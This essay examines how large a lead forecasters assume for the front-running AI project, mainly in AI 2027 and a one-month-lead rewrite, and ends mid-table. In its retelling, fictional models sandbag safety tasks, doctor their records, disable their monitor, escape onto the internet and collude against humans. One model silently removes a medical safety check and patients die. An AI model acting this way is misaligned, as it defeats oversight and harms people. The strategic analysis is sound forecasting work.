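# How far ahead is the leading AI project assumed to be? Margins in AGI scenario forecasts and what follows from them

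## What it means to be months ahead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most of the tasks people do now. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, and even more about what happens afterwards. Some write scenario forecasts, which are dated stories, often with invented companies, about how one particular future might go. The best-known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, which tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" and aimed to predict rather than recommend. A strategy essay recommends a course of action, such as a government racing or slowing down. The same people can write both. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

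Scenarios and policy advice both depend on how far ahead the leading project is, even when the author gives no figure. A company that discovers its best model is dangerous can stop and repair it if the nearest rival is a year behind, but if the rival is a month behind, stopping for long means giving up first place. Similarly, an essayist who wants the United States to bargain with China from a position of strength assumes a US lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert statements, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if progress becomes fast enough.

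### A lead in calendar time

The leading project is the company or state programme whose best AI system, released or not, is the most capable at a given moment. Every other project is a follower. The lead, or margin, is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leading project's current capability.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measures how long open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, take to match closed ones. It divides the scores on each test into steps, usually of five percentage points, and counts the time between the first closed model passing a step and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model of the kind that reasons at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 on 20 January 2025,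 and R1 reached several of the same scores on the same tests. The analysis counts this as a gap of about 4.3 months.

That figure came from hindsight. A lead is defined by how long the follower will take to catch up, but in September 2024 an observer could only have guessed how long DeepSeek would take. Analysts can measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking and backward-looking figures differ when the leader has just made a jump. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. On a broad capability index, Kimi K3 matched the level American models had reached 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, and scaling01 projected that Moonshot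 would need about 8.6 months from that date to match it. A scenario writer who uses a published lag as the leader's lead may therefore understate the lead.

### What changes the figure

Outsiders mostly see release dates, but companies have their best models before they release them. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay from the research group Redwood Research, note that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. They think competition has since shortened these delays, but some delay remains. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), and announced it on 7 April, when only selected partners got access. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal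 AI Model Use*, say that frontier companies normally use models internally for weeks or months before release.

Comparing release dates can badly understate a lead. If the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while a follower finishes an equal model in June and releases it at once, the release dates are one month apart but the real lead is five months. Comparing a follower's release date with the date the leader had a similar system internally can overstate the lead. In *AI 2027*, the trailing American companies release systems in July 2027 that approach what the fictional front-runner OpenBrain had internally in January. Some of those six months could be the rivals' own delay before release. Buck and Anders add that a company confident of a solid lead has less reason to release anything, so public comparisons are likely to mislead most when the lead is longest.

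What a lead means also depends on who is second. The company lead is the gap between the first company and the next; the national lead is the gap between the best projects of two countries. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) opens with OpenBrain one month ahead of two American rivals and more than six months ahead of the best Chinese company, so "months ahead" describes its lead over China but hardly its lead over the American rivals. A policy can change one lead without changing the other. Export controls on chips, for example, may lengthen the national lead without affecting the company lead. In *AI 2027* the White House drafts a plan to take the trailing American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute (the chips and processing power that train and run AI) from 20% to 50%. That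 would remove most of OpenBrain's American competition, whatever its effect on the lead over China.

Some writers state the gap as a difference in test scores instead of time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Stanford AI Index figures in which the top American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% ahead in February 2025. Converting those percentages to months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. The research group Epoch AI reports both units for open-weight models, which in early 2026 were an average of 8 points, or four months, behind closed models on its own capability index. Raw scores may also have converged partly because the tests became too easy. On MMLU, an old multiple-choice exam, the American advantage fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, but the exam can't separate good models once they all score near full marks.

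The size of the lead in months depends on the test used. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index weighted towards everyday coding and office work, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the broader index. The LessWrong analysts found open-weight models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones, probably partly because developers train, deliberately or not, on questions they can see. A general index may also be less useful for assessing a specific risk such as cyberattacks than the figure of six to seven months that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists for hacking-related skills in October 2026.

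All of these are gaps at today's pace of research. Most scenario writers care about the gap later, when AI systems take over AI research and the pace changes.

### When AI does the research

*AI 2027* measures how much AI speeds up research with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a project improves its algorithms with AI help than without. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including waiting for experiments to finish, so it is far lower than the speed of the AI itself. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate that making the coding part of research about a hundred times faster would give a multiplier of only 5, because the other steps would become the bottleneck. Better algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress, and extra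 compute for the rest, so when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, its overall progress is about five times faster than normal.

Kokotajlo and Lifland attach a multiplier to each of four milestones. The right-hand column converts it into ordinary research time.

| Milestone | Multiplier | One week with AI equals, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaper | 5 | 5 weeks |
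| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all of AI research | 25 | about 6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | about 5 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | about 38 years |

The forecast dates each milestone by estimating how long humans alone would need to reach it from the previous one, then speeding that up by the multipliers at the two milestones. The guess for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher is four years of human work, with a 15% chance that the step takes no time. The simulation converts this to about 0.3 years. The median estimate for takeoff, the whole period from AI that automates AI research to AI that far surpasses humans at all cognitive work, is about one year. If superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The forecast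 has carried a warning since December 2025 that it relies substantially on intuition.

A high multiplier also doesn't guarantee that decades of discoveries remain. In an example from *AI 2027*, the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves every year until the multiplier jumps to 100. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the gains run out.

With human researchers, a follower two months behind lacks two months of research. If the leader has spent those two months at a multiplier of 25, the follower lacks fifty months' worth of algorithmic work, a little over four years. Buck and Anders make the same observation about inside information, that a two-month gap is not always the same size.

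The follower also speeds up during takeoff. With a multiplier of 10, it can work through a backlog of six months of ordinary algorithmic research in about eighteen days, if compute is no obstacle. A lead can therefore shrink in calendar time while the difference in capability grows. Something like this happens in *AI 2027*, where China, helped by a stolen model, goes from six months behind in mid-2026 to two months behind in August 2027 but is in a worse position, with a multiplier of 10 against America's 25. Applying a lag measured today to a takeoff scenario requires assumptions about how both projects' speeds change.

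### Ahead of whom, and in control of what

In many of these scenarios, the leader gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to prevent all rivals from catching up or resisting. How large a lead in time would give a project that much power over its rivals is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates the problem with a ladder of capability levels, on which an actor at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one just behind. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay summarising a RAND report of the same name, draws a similar distinction in economic terms, between being ahead and having a self-reinforcing lead.

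Writers also mean different things by "control". Control is concentrated when one person, small group, company or government directs the most capable AI without effective checks. Many writers add a case in which no human directs the AI at all.

One country may come to dominate the others. This would depend on the country's lead at the time of takeoff, and one company's lead over another would hardly matter. The United States could overpower everyone else even if it had three equally advanced companies, provided its government could direct what they built.

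A single company may instead pull ahead of both its competitors and its own government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a long study of how a few people might use AI to seize power, gives reasons to expect fewer leading projects over time, including rising training costs and the acceleration available to whoever automates research first. A front-runner could then extend its lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. The obvious measure of this danger is the company's lead over its competitors, but the gap between its internal models and whatever AI the government has also matters. A company one month ahead of its nearest competitor could be much further ahead of the officials who are supposed to supervise it.

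The lead may also belong to a faction inside the project, such as a chief executive with a few allies or the officials in charge of a state programme. Forethought describes leaders who demand exclusive access to the strongest models, replace their staff with AI that obeys only them, and have that AI build a hidden loyalty into its successors, including those the army later buys. The important margin here is between the people with access and everyone else, including their own colleagues, and it can be wide even when the company has no lead over its rivals. Forethought considers the danger significantly higher with a sole leading project, but still serious with several equally capable ones. A long company lead adds to the danger because outside auditors would have to look for hidden loyalties using weaker AI than the people who planted them had.

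These outcomes can follow one another, which may be why authors treat them as one. Forethought notes that a successful coup in the leading country could give the plotters control over the rest of the world. The plotters might also be using AI that only pretends to obey them, in which case their victory would be temporary.

That last possibility is control by the AI systems themselves. Amadori and colleagues sort expert views into three doctrines. One holds that the first superintelligence will make its owner supreme, another that it will escape its owner, and the third that AI will replace much human work without upending the balance of power. People who hold the first two largely agree about the pace of progress but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control the result. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 story, American officials must decide whether to race ahead with a misaligned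 model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If they do, neither the United States nor China wins. A lead over other humans does not give anyone control of such a model, but it does let a project slow down for safety work until a follower catches up. A one-month lead therefore allows at most one month of caution. A longer lead might lower the risk of losing control to the AI while raising the risk that a company, or a faction within it, ends up in control of everyone else.

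## AI 2027: the margins in the story and the evidence for them

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is two months ahead of China when it has to decide whether to slow down, and slowing down turns out to set it back about three months. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain makes up the difference by taking over the computers of its American competitors, and a committee of executives and officials ends up in charge of the combined project. The length of the lead therefore affects who controls superintelligence. *AI 2027* gives reasons for some of its margins in footnotes and supplements, but others were simply chosen.

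### The margins by date

OpenBrain's Chinese counterpart is DeepCent. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, a model that may be working against it, in the race ending and stops using it in the slowdown ending.

| Date in the story | Follower | Distance behind OpenBrain | Support for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Other companies | 3 to 9 months | The authors "imagine" it |
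| Mid-2026 | DeepCent | About 6 months | A footnote comparing two real models |
| July 2027 | Other American companies | About 6 months, from OpenBrain's internal model to their releases | No stated source |
| August to October 2027 | DeepCent | 2 months | A theft explains the direction, but the size is a guess |
| November 2027, race ending | DeepCent | 3 months | Compute explains the direction, but the size is a guess |
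| December 2027, slowdown ending | DeepCent | Level | The cost of the slowdown |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | DeepCent | "Close behind", with a research multiplier of 150 against 200 | Compute shares, and multipliers that the authors call highly uncertain |

OpenBrain's lead over other American companies hardly changes. In early 2026 several competitors publicly match Agent-0, an early OpenBrain model. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the story's supplement on chips, dates the end of Agent-0's training to May 2025, so the competitors are eight to ten months behind, including any delay before their own releases. In July 2027 the trailing American companies are about six months behind, measured the same way. By then AI has made OpenBrain's research at least ten times faster, but its lead in calendar time has not grown.

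The lead over China changes much more. DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026, mainly because it lacks chips. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, and for a few weeks the two projects have nearly the same AI. But DeepCent still has to get Agent-2 running efficiently with about half of OpenBrain's compute, and by March OpenBrain has used its own copies to build Agent-3. DeepCent is two months behind in August. AI 2027 projects that the gap will widen after that, because the United States has tightened its export controls and caught the last Chinese spy.

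After the theft, OpenBrain leads China by two months. Its lead over the other American companies is probably longer, even without the rivals' release delays. This reverses the usual assumption that a country's second-best company is closer to the front than any foreign one.

### Where the numbers come from

The six-month margin is the best supported in the story, though the evidence for it is limited. The footnote compares DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1, a model of similar ability released only a month earlier, in December 2024. AI 2027 argues that the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and so had something about as good as R1 a few months before o1's release.

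That is a good reason to reject one month, but it doesn't justify six. One month plus "a few" could be four or five. Counting from the earlier o1-preview gives 4.3 months, the figure in the LessWrong analysis. If OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, as Buck and Anders write, the gap could be around a year or more, although the first internal version was presumably weaker than the one OpenAI released. Six months is a reasonable choice from that range, but it also depends on the assumption that the gap in mid-2026 would be about the same as in January 2025.

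Other estimates of the American lead are similar to the story's or slightly higher. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* (Covino and Delaney) cites experts who put China 7 to 10 months behind after DeepSeek's success. In June 2026, when the story puts the lead at six months, former White House AI czar David Sacks put it at six to nine, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

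*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the story's security supplement, also uses the six-month lead, but it takes the figure from the scenario and so isn't a second source for it. Dean expects American companies to improve their security in 2026 partly because a six-month lead becomes more valuable once AI speeds up research.

Dean gives evidence for the theft itself. Dean judges that in 2025 the leading American start-ups could not reliably keep out organised criminals or dishonest insiders, let alone a major intelligence agency. Organisers also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops, and the respondents largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. In the story, the theft happens in February 2027, just before AI takes over most of the research, when a stolen model is most useful to a follower. The poll is evidence for a theft this decade, but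 not for that month in particular or for how much time the thief would gain.

The two-month figure fits the other numbers in AI 2027, though AI 2027 doesn't derive it from the theft. Dean's compute supplement gives OpenBrain an average research multiplier of 10 for April to June 2027. DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 in August, so it is roughly where OpenBrain was two or three months earlier. This consistency doesn't make the two-month figure any likelier to be right, since both multipliers come from the same picture of how takeoff would go.

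The story's compute figures are better supported. Dean calls the estimates of chip production and distribution "uncertain but informed" and says they are relatively independent of the rest of the scenario. The estimates of how a leading company would divide its chips between training, experiments and customers are only a best guess. In this forecast, the leading company's share of the world's AI compute rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. China's total share stays at about 13%, but the part it uses to develop AGI rises from 3% to 12%. OpenBrain therefore has about twice as much compute as DeepCent, and AI 2027 gives this as the main reason DeepCent progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace in August 2027.

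So the compute forecast supports a difference in speed between the two countries, but it offers much less support for OpenBrain's lead over its domestic competitors. Dean assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI is the leading company, and gives it 20% of world compute in December 2027, against 16% for Google's AGI work, 12% for xAI and 11% for Anthropic. An advantage of 20% to 16% over Google doesn't obviously put a company six months ahead, so most of the lead would have to come from something else. AI 2027 says OpenBrain is faster than its competitors because it concentrates early on AI that helps with AI research.

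More recent data on chips only partly match Dean's forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Dean's 13% is not directly comparable, because it counts the chips that China uses, including many in Malaysia and Singapore. But Dean also forecasts that just four Chinese companies would own 8 to 9%, which suggests that the story gives China too many chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's compute is growing faster than the industry's, as Dean expected. But so is Anthropic's, and some forecasts give the two companies about the same capacity. Both could therefore gain a larger share of the world's compute without either getting ahead of the other.

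The authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. An exercise can show what people do when the organisers tell them that China is two months behind, but not whether China would be that far behind.

*AI 2027* bases its forecast for 2025 and 2026 mostly on extrapolated trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, it treats progress up to five times faster or slower than in the story as plausible. The six-month gap falls in the earlier, better-supported period, while the two-month gap, which matters far more to the plot, falls in the later one. Since publication, the AI Futures Project has judged that events are moving 70 to 90% as fast as the story predicted, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the full automation of coding three to five years later than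 its previous model did. The six-month gap could survive such a delay, but the two-month gap is more fragile because it depends on a theft just before takeoff.

### Two months as a reason not to stop

By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company's safety researchers have several reasons to distrust it. When they add random noise to copies of the model, its performance on some safety tasks improves, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Each finding could have an innocent explanation.

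The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but worry that a pause could give China the lead and "with it, control over the future". In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press, and the White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to manage the project. Opponents of a pause tell the committee that the United States would lose its lead unless it sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive proposes a compromise of more safety training and closer monitoring, with research continuing at almost full speed.

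The two-month lead is a strong argument for continuing, but it doesn't settle the committee's decision. In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down. The lead and the evidence are the same in both, and only two members need to change their minds. In its summary of the story, the AI Futures Project adds that the people making the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down. That would give them a motive to continue even if the lead were a year.

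Nobody in the debate seems worried about the other American companies, which are too far behind to gain much from a short pause. OpenBrain also has enough support from the President to defeat their attempts to have it regulated. A pause would be different with several American rivals close behind, as in the one-month version of the story that the AI Futures Project published later.

In the race ending, the lead grows to three months by November, which should make a pause less risky. China's leader fears that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have given him reason to fear AI itself, so he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. But the same committee is also giving more autonomy to Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 has designed, partly because China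 is only a few months behind. They treat three months as a winning lead when China proposes a treaty, but as a reason to hurry when they decide how careful to be with Agent-5. If real officials reasoned like this, adding a month or two to the lead would do little to make them more cautious.

### A slowdown that costs more than the lead

A project that slows down for safety work is spending its lead. In the slowdown ending OpenBrain spends more than it has.

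OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise as before. They question isolated copies of the model about its past research, and the copies contradict one another. OpenBrain now has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and replaces it with Safer-1, which reasons in English that humans can read. Safer-1 is therefore much easier to monitor but less capable. It makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. In January 2028 a better model, Safer-2, roughly matches what Agent-4 could do in October.

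By these dates, the slowdown sets OpenBrain back about three months. DeepCent was two months behind in October, so it should reach the level of October's Agent-4 in December, a month before OpenBrain gets back there. AI 2027 instead describes the two projects as about level in December. American cyberattacks could account for the difference. AI 2027 estimates in a footnote that these attacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, slow DeepCent by about 25%. Two months of work at three-quarters speed takes about 2.7 months, so DeepCent would draw level around the turn of the year.

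OpenBrain needs more compute to regain the lead. In August the White House drew up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry for national defence. In November the President uses the Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. This is feasible under Dean's forecast, in which Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta together use 45% of world compute for AGI work by the end of 2027. OpenBrain would need about two-thirds of that.

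The politics may be harder. In the scenario, the companies' leaders cooperate because they distrust OpenBrain's safety record and get positions in the combined project. They accept token payments for their compute and don't sue. AI 2027 admits that if the leaders resisted, taking the data centres would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

The extra compute is so valuable because AI now does all the research in both countries. Earlier, brilliant human researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, and AI 2027 gives one of DeepSeek's models as an example. By February 2028, OpenBrain's Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200, while DeepCent's model has 150. The true difference in speed may be larger, because the multiplier compares each project with its own pace without AI and so may leave out much of OpenBrain's fivefold advantage in compute. American cyberattacks are also slowing China's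 progress by 40%.

All this depends on the safety work succeeding quickly. AI 2027 says its ending makes optimistic assumptions about how hard AI is to align. If OpenBrain had needed six months to match October's Agent-4 safely, DeepCent would have got there about four months earlier, not counting the effect of cyberattacks. More compute might not have been enough for OpenBrain to overtake it.

### Does a close race concentrate power at home?

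The merger suggests that a narrow lead over China could concentrate power within the United States. Officials plan the merger in case America's lead is in danger, and the President carries it out when the lead is disappearing. Six American companies were trying to build AGI before the merger, and only one project remains afterwards.

Something similar happens earlier in China. In mid-2026 the General Secretary starts to nationalise AI research because China is behind. Over the next year the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent, and by August 2027 the group has almost all of China's AI compute. Both governments combine their countries' projects because they are afraid of losing.

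Rivalry with China also reduces the number of people inside OpenBrain who know what it is doing. After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and soon everyone who works on its models needs a security clearance. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some who sympathise with AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers. In Dean's forecast, the number of employees with broad access to recent research secrets falls from about 2,000 in 2026 to 200 in 2027, and to around 100 by the end of that year. Part of the fall is due to automation, because a company needs fewer people when AI does the research. But a faction that wanted to misuse the AI would still have far fewer colleagues to deceive.

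The merger happens because OpenBrain slows down while its lead is narrow, and the narrow lead alone would not have caused it. DeepCent is two months behind from August to October, and in those months the government leaves the other companies alone. In the race ending, the government has no need to merge them because OpenBrain stays ahead. With a twelve-month lead, OpenBrain could have given up the same three months, stayed nine months ahead, and done without its competitors' chips. So when a country's lead is narrow, slowing down out of caution risks losing it, and pooling the country's compute is one way to reduce that risk.

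The story includes ways to respond to a narrow lead other than a merger. The Pentagon has drawn up plans to attack Chinese data centres. In both endings, China also wants an agreement to slow down. It approaches American diplomats as early as August 2027, but they show no interest, and the White House prefers to increase its lead. By December of the slowdown ending, both countries have been working on technology to verify an agreement, but neither is convinced that it would stop the other from cheating. If the two countries had reached a deal before November, OpenBrain could have slowed down without taking anyone's data centres. An American government that was more willing to negotiate might therefore respond to a narrow lead without a merger.

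After the merger, the enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives, some from the companies that gave up their projects, and five to ten officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve changes to the "Spec", the document of goals and rules that OpenBrain trains its AI to follow. Members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly get its help in plotting against the rest. A few members fantasise about taking over the world, but they hold back partly because their allies might betray them and partly because it is hard to keep an AI's loyalty secret when other people can read its reasoning.

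The merger concentrates power much more than six competing companies would, but perhaps less than OpenBrain winning by itself, because more people have to agree before anyone can use the AI to seize power. A long lead over China would have removed the pressure to merge, but OpenBrain would still have been months ahead of its American competitors, so its chief executive might have had fewer equals to answer to. The government would probably have stepped in anyway, since the White House created the Oversight Committee partly out of fear that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful.

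AI 2027 describes a believable route from a narrow national lead to a single American project, but one story can't show how often governments would take that route or how likely the rest of the story is. The authors wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation. They then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, though they don't recommend the result.

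### Who controls the AI in each ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain and the government at first still formally supervise Agent-5, and most senior officials come to depend on its advice. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always approve its recommendations, and it has disabled the system that is supposed to monitor it.

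OpenBrain's three-month lead gains Americans nothing, because none of them controls Agent-5. Agent-5 also has to share the future with DeepCent-2, the less capable Chinese model. DeepCent-2 has different goals but is also misaligned, and the two systems agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 they persuade both countries to replace them with a jointly designed successor, which secretly serves the goals of both AIs and kills almost everyone in 2030.

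In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 as Safer-4, an aligned AI that obeys the Oversight Committee. The committee includes the President and several of his allies, but few supporters of the other party's candidate, and it could use Safer-4 to decide that year's presidential election. It still gives both campaigns roughly equal help, partly on principle and partly because a member who objected to favoring one side could go to the press, and the Vice President wins.

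AI 2027 presents this arrangement as unstable. The public would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand that the committee give it up. The committee would then either do so, perhaps handing power to Congress first, or use the AI to subvert democracy, possibly after purging some of its own members. If it chose to keep power, it could probably do so indefinitely. AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible. The AI Futures Project labels this part of its timeline "OpenBrain Committee Takeover". Control could therefore become highly concentrated even if the AI is safe and the election is mostly fair.

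The United States also comes to dominate the world. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to the power behind each, and Safer-4 gets most. Around 2030 they help bring about a bloodless coup in China, and other countries join a world government that the United States obviously controls.

Safer-4 gets the larger share because America has more compute, but China's government falls because DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China and is willing to betray it. An AI loyal to Beijing would presumably have bargained for the government's survival, even from a weaker position. DeepCent suspected in January 2028 that its model was misaligned, but it had a fifth of OpenBrain's compute and thought it couldn't slow down without falling further behind. It chose a quick fix that its experts hoped would work. OpenBrain produced its first aligned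 model in the same month, when it had no clear lead.

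## The AI 2027 story rewritten with a one-month lead

OpenBrain's American rivals hardly matter in *AI 2027* until the President takes their computers. In January 2026, AI Futures Project published another version, by Steven Veld, in which two American companies begin 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain. It is the closest thing to an experiment on the size of the lead. Veld kept the original's dates and several of its characters, and left China more than six months behind. He thinks the story is what would most likely happen, while Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped choose the events, agree only that it is plausible.

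### The missing American companies

Critics had already objected to the single front-runner in AI 2027. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together, and that putting the competitors three or more months behind leaves out much of the race. Harms expects them to stay close because knowledge leaks. Researchers talk at parties and take ideas to new employers, whatever they have signed, while companies publish results and spies steal secrets. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it. Harms knows that AI 2027 predicts wider gaps once the best internal models speed up research, but thinks the leaks will continue.

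Some of these leaks might stop during takeoff, because AIs that do research don't change jobs and fewer and fewer people at OpenBrain have access to its secrets. Theft would still be possible, though, and a stolen model may help a follower more than a new employee would.

Kokotajlo replied that his team doesn't group the companies together in its war games. Over the previous six months he had also realised that the race was closer than he had thought, which counted against this part of *AI 2027*. But he still thought a single front-runner was a reasonable guess. Even if OpenAI's stumbles had made the race close for now, he expected a lead of a couple of months to return within a few years through regression to the mean, as unusual situations tend to give way to ordinary ones. That argument works only if such a lead is ordinary, and the industry is too young for anyone to be sure. A couple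 of months is also less than the three to nine that *AI 2027* assumes.

Gatlen, a critic writing on LessWrong, finds the original story inconsistent. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, had defended the single leader by arguing that most industries have one, if only by a few months, and that AI research would accelerate so much that a small lead in time would become a big gap in capability. Gatlen asks why DeepCent then stays close while Anthropic and Google DeepMind fall behind. DeepCent's theft of Agent-2 explains part of the difference, but Gatlen points out that the American companies could learn from OpenBrain's released models, papers and former staff. Alexander's argument also applies to a one-month lead, so it is a reason to care about small leads but not to expect a six-month lead.

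SE Gyges is more suspicious in *AGI probably not 2027* (2025), reading OpenBrain as OpenAI and the story as a pitch to OpenAI's investors, who would like to hear about a lead of three to nine months and could hardly check it. This seems unfair to Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. One commenter thought Gyges had misread the name but agreed about the assumption, writing that a well-informed reader would notice at once that one American company had got so far ahead that the other American companies mattered less than China.

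*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), published in February, revised the lead among the top American companies from three to nine months down to "more like" zero to two. A reader answered that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because each was ahead in different areas. The reader also thought that customers now got the best coding models only about a month after the companies themselves, and one of the AI Futures Project authors agreed. If so, less of the lead was hidden than *AI 2027* had suggested, although Anthropic then kept Mythos Preview to itself for six weeks that spring. In September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing each other towards superintelligence" (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

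### Three companies instead of one

Veld gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. OpenBrain gains its one-month lead by using Agent-2 for its own research before the model is finished. It then lets its models reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that carry more information than text but people can't read. NeuroMorph copies the idea. Elaris tries it too, finds it makes bad behaviour harder to catch, and sticks to readable text because it values its reputation for reliability.

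All three need money for more chips and power. Some executives want more time to fix their models, but they lose the argument to others who fear that the first company to market will get the customers and the investment. In May and June 2027 the companies release agents that can do a large share of software engineering and other remote work, and unemployment jumps. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses its medicines. To make the system faster, the model removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. The model's logs show that it had identified the risk but did not report it.

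After protests in several states, Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their best models for security testing, and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Some of this work produces better methods for detecting deception, which Elaris uses to train Elara-3, a model that reasons in neuralese without the earlier misbehaviour. But the caution slows both companies. By August OpenBrain is pulling further ahead, and the chief executives of the other two companies are privately discussing a merger.

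OpenBrain's Agent-4 arrives in September and works against its makers, as in the original. In October, a memo about it leaks, which pushes the two followers to merge. NeuroMorph becomes part of Elaris, and NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the new company. The President then orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to examine each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has already doctored its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Experts still conclude that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, and the President has it shut down. Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls.

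Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. DeepCent's own model secretly cooperates with the copy and improves so quickly that China is ahead by early November. The President responds by using the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. More than 300,000 AI researchers work to improve Elara-3, and Elaris devotes 20% of its compute to alignment and control, compared with OpenBrain's 3%. A new Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders makes the decisions that matter for national security.

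Agent-4 also escapes onto the internet. It publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments as protection against American domination. The United States threatens sanctions against countries that use Agent-4, and offers 15% of its AI compute to governments that let American inspectors into their large data centres. It also gives its closest allies limited votes on the Oversight Committee. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, reject the offer and run Agent-4 anyway. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States keeps improving its AI.

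By then Elaris has narrowly regained the lead, and American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 persuades them to make a deal instead. The public part is an arms-control treaty that at first shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute. The secret part divides space among the three AIs. A new system called Consensus-1 will enforce both parts.

### One project again

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | One-month version |
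|---|---|---|---|
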